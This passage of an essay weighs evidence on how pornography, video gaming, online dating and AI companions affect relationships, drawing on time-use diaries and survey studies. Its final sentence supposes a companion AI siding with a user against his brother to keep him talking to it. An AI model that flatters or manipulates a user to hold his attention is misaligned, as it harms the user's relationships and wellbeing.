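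Brian Willoughby, the critic of dating apps, has found that people who use more pornography have less stable relationships. In a BYU press release, he called pornography use a "risk factor". But he told PsyPost (*Pornography use tends to have a negative association with relationship stability*, 2023) that his study could not determine whether pornography use made relationships less stable or the reverse, because people in poor relationships may use pornography to cope. The study found no direct link between pornography use and satisfaction.

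Way and colleagues describe the wider research as mixed. One meta-analysis of 50 studies linked pornography to lower satisfaction, while a later survey of more than 3,500 men found no link between satisfaction and how often they watched it. Most of the studies that Way and colleagues review surveyed people only once.

There is little good evidence that pornography stops people from marrying, but moderate evidence that it is linked to trouble in some couples, particularly when one partner watches alone. If disapproval causes part of that trouble, then a technology's effects depend partly on whether people accept it. A wife who doesn't mind her husband's AI companion may be hurt less by it, but he could still give it attention that would otherwise go to her.

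### Video games and young men's time

The Institute for Family Studies' *Retreat from Reality* argues that gaming and other online entertainment distract lonely young men from forming real relationships. The best data on this come from economists who were mainly interested in work. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did on the previous day. These are the results for men aged 21 to 30, leaving out full-time students under 25:

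| Hours per week | 2004–2007 | 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| Video games | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| All recreational computer use, including games | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Television and films | 17.4 | 15.8 |
| Socialising | 7.8 | 7.6 |

Young men worked less and played more, but they may have played more only because they couldn't find work. To separate this explanation from the possibility that games led them to work less, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how much extra time young men spend on computers when they have more free time. They compared groups from regions, industries and levels of education that the 2008 recession affected unequally. A young man with 1% more free time spent about 2.5% more time on recreational computing, a much larger increase than for most other activities.

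On that basis, the growth in free time explains only a little over a third of the rise in computer use. The researchers attribute the rest to better games and other improvements, such as online play. They calculated that these improvements made free time more attractive relative to work, to the same degree as a 2.5% pay cut. That was enough to reduce young men's working hours by about 2.2%, or 50 minutes a week, which is nearly half of the fall in the table. An earlier draft, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017), put the reduction in hours at 1.5% to 3%.

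That estimate warrants caution. Between 2000 and 2018, yearly working hours fell by 10.9% for young men, but they also fell by 7.5% for older men, whose gaming barely increased. Something else must explain most of the older men's decline, and it probably affected young men too. Among young men with jobs, computer use rose by 1.9 hours a week but television watching fell by 1.4, so their total screen time barely changed. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo instead attribute the decline in work to fewer young men being married. Aguiar and colleagues themselves say that games explain little of the fall in work during the recession, and that they can't tell whether gaming is habit-forming.

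The most useful figure for relationships is time spent socialising, which includes dating, parties and visits to friends and relatives. It fell by only 12 minutes a week, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about an hour to a rise of about half an hour. Gaming seems to have taken time mostly from television and perhaps from work. The diaries may even overstate the loss of company, because they record an evening of playing online with friends as computer use.

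An average can hide a minority who withdraw from other people, though. In 2014–2017, young men without jobs spent about 6.8 hours a week socialising and 12 hours on recreational computing, up from 5.4 a decade earlier. The diaries cover one day per person, so we can't tell from them whether the heaviest players had stopped seeing friends or had never seen them much. The young men may not have felt any loss. Zuegel's *Kinky labor supply and the attention tax* quotes the economists' finding that young men reported being happier over this period, despite worse job prospects.

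Some evidence suggests that gaming reduces casual sex. Rutgers' *Study finds alcohol, video games and living with parents affect young men's* reports that the share of men aged 18 to 23 who had had casual sex in the past month fell from 38% in 2007 to 24% in 2017. Gaming statistically accounted for about a quarter of the drop, and reduced drinking for more than a third. Among women, the share fell from 31% to 22%, and gaming didn't help explain the decline. Gaming may not be the cause even among men, since those with no one to go out with may play more games. The study left out people in relationships, so it can't show whether games prevent men from finding a lasting partner.

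### Comparing the four technologies

| | Is another human involved? | Does the product itself meet the need? | Can people share their use openly with a partner? | How good is the evidence on relationships? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating | Yes, as the intended partner | No, it introduces someone who might | Rarely relevant, since most couples stop using it | Fairly good for couples who met on dating sites, weaker for apps and for marriage rates |
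| Pornography | Usually only on the screen | Yes for sexual pleasure, no for company | Some couples do, but many people hide it | Many studies, but few follow people over time |
| Video games | Often, as another player | Yes for entertainment, and partly for company | Yes, and couples can play together | Good on how people spend time, poor on partnership |
| AI companions | No | Partly, including the wish for company and affection | Sometimes, but many users hide it | Short trials on loneliness, very little on couples |

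Pornography resembles AI companions more closely than online dating does in two respects that could affect a marriage. Both meet a need that a partner might otherwise meet, and people often use them secretly. The research on pornography gives some reason to expect AI companions to cause more trouble in couples where one partner uses them alone and the other objects, but much less reason to expect fewer people to marry.

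Pornography also shows that a technology can spread widely without becoming respectable. In the study that Malcolm and Naufal cite, 87% of young men used it but only 67% considered it acceptable. AI companions could follow the same path, with many people using them but few mentioning it to their friends, instead of the path Kuyda predicts.

Games are the better guide to displacement because the diaries record which activities lost time. A man who talks to a chatbot instead of visiting his brother loses human contact, but he may lose none if he would otherwise have been watching television. Researchers could find out which is more common if time diaries had a separate category for conversations with AI. Aguiar and colleagues' figure for recreational computer use combines online chatting with games and browsing.

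None of the earlier products does everything an AI companion does. A pornographic film is the same whoever watches it. Characters in most games speak lines written in advance, and a warm reply from another player comes from a person, who may become a friend. A companion can answer what the user has just said, remember earlier conversations and tell him that it loves him. Malcolm and Naufal's theory concerns only one reason for marrying, sex. A companion may also offer some of the conversation, reassurance and affection that people marry for, so a weak effect of pornography on marriage doesn't mean that companions will have a weak effect too.

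The same abilities could also make companions less harmful than pornography or games. A companion that remembers a user's quarrel with his brother could encourage him to call and apologise, or it could agree that the brother was unreasonable and keep the user talking to it.
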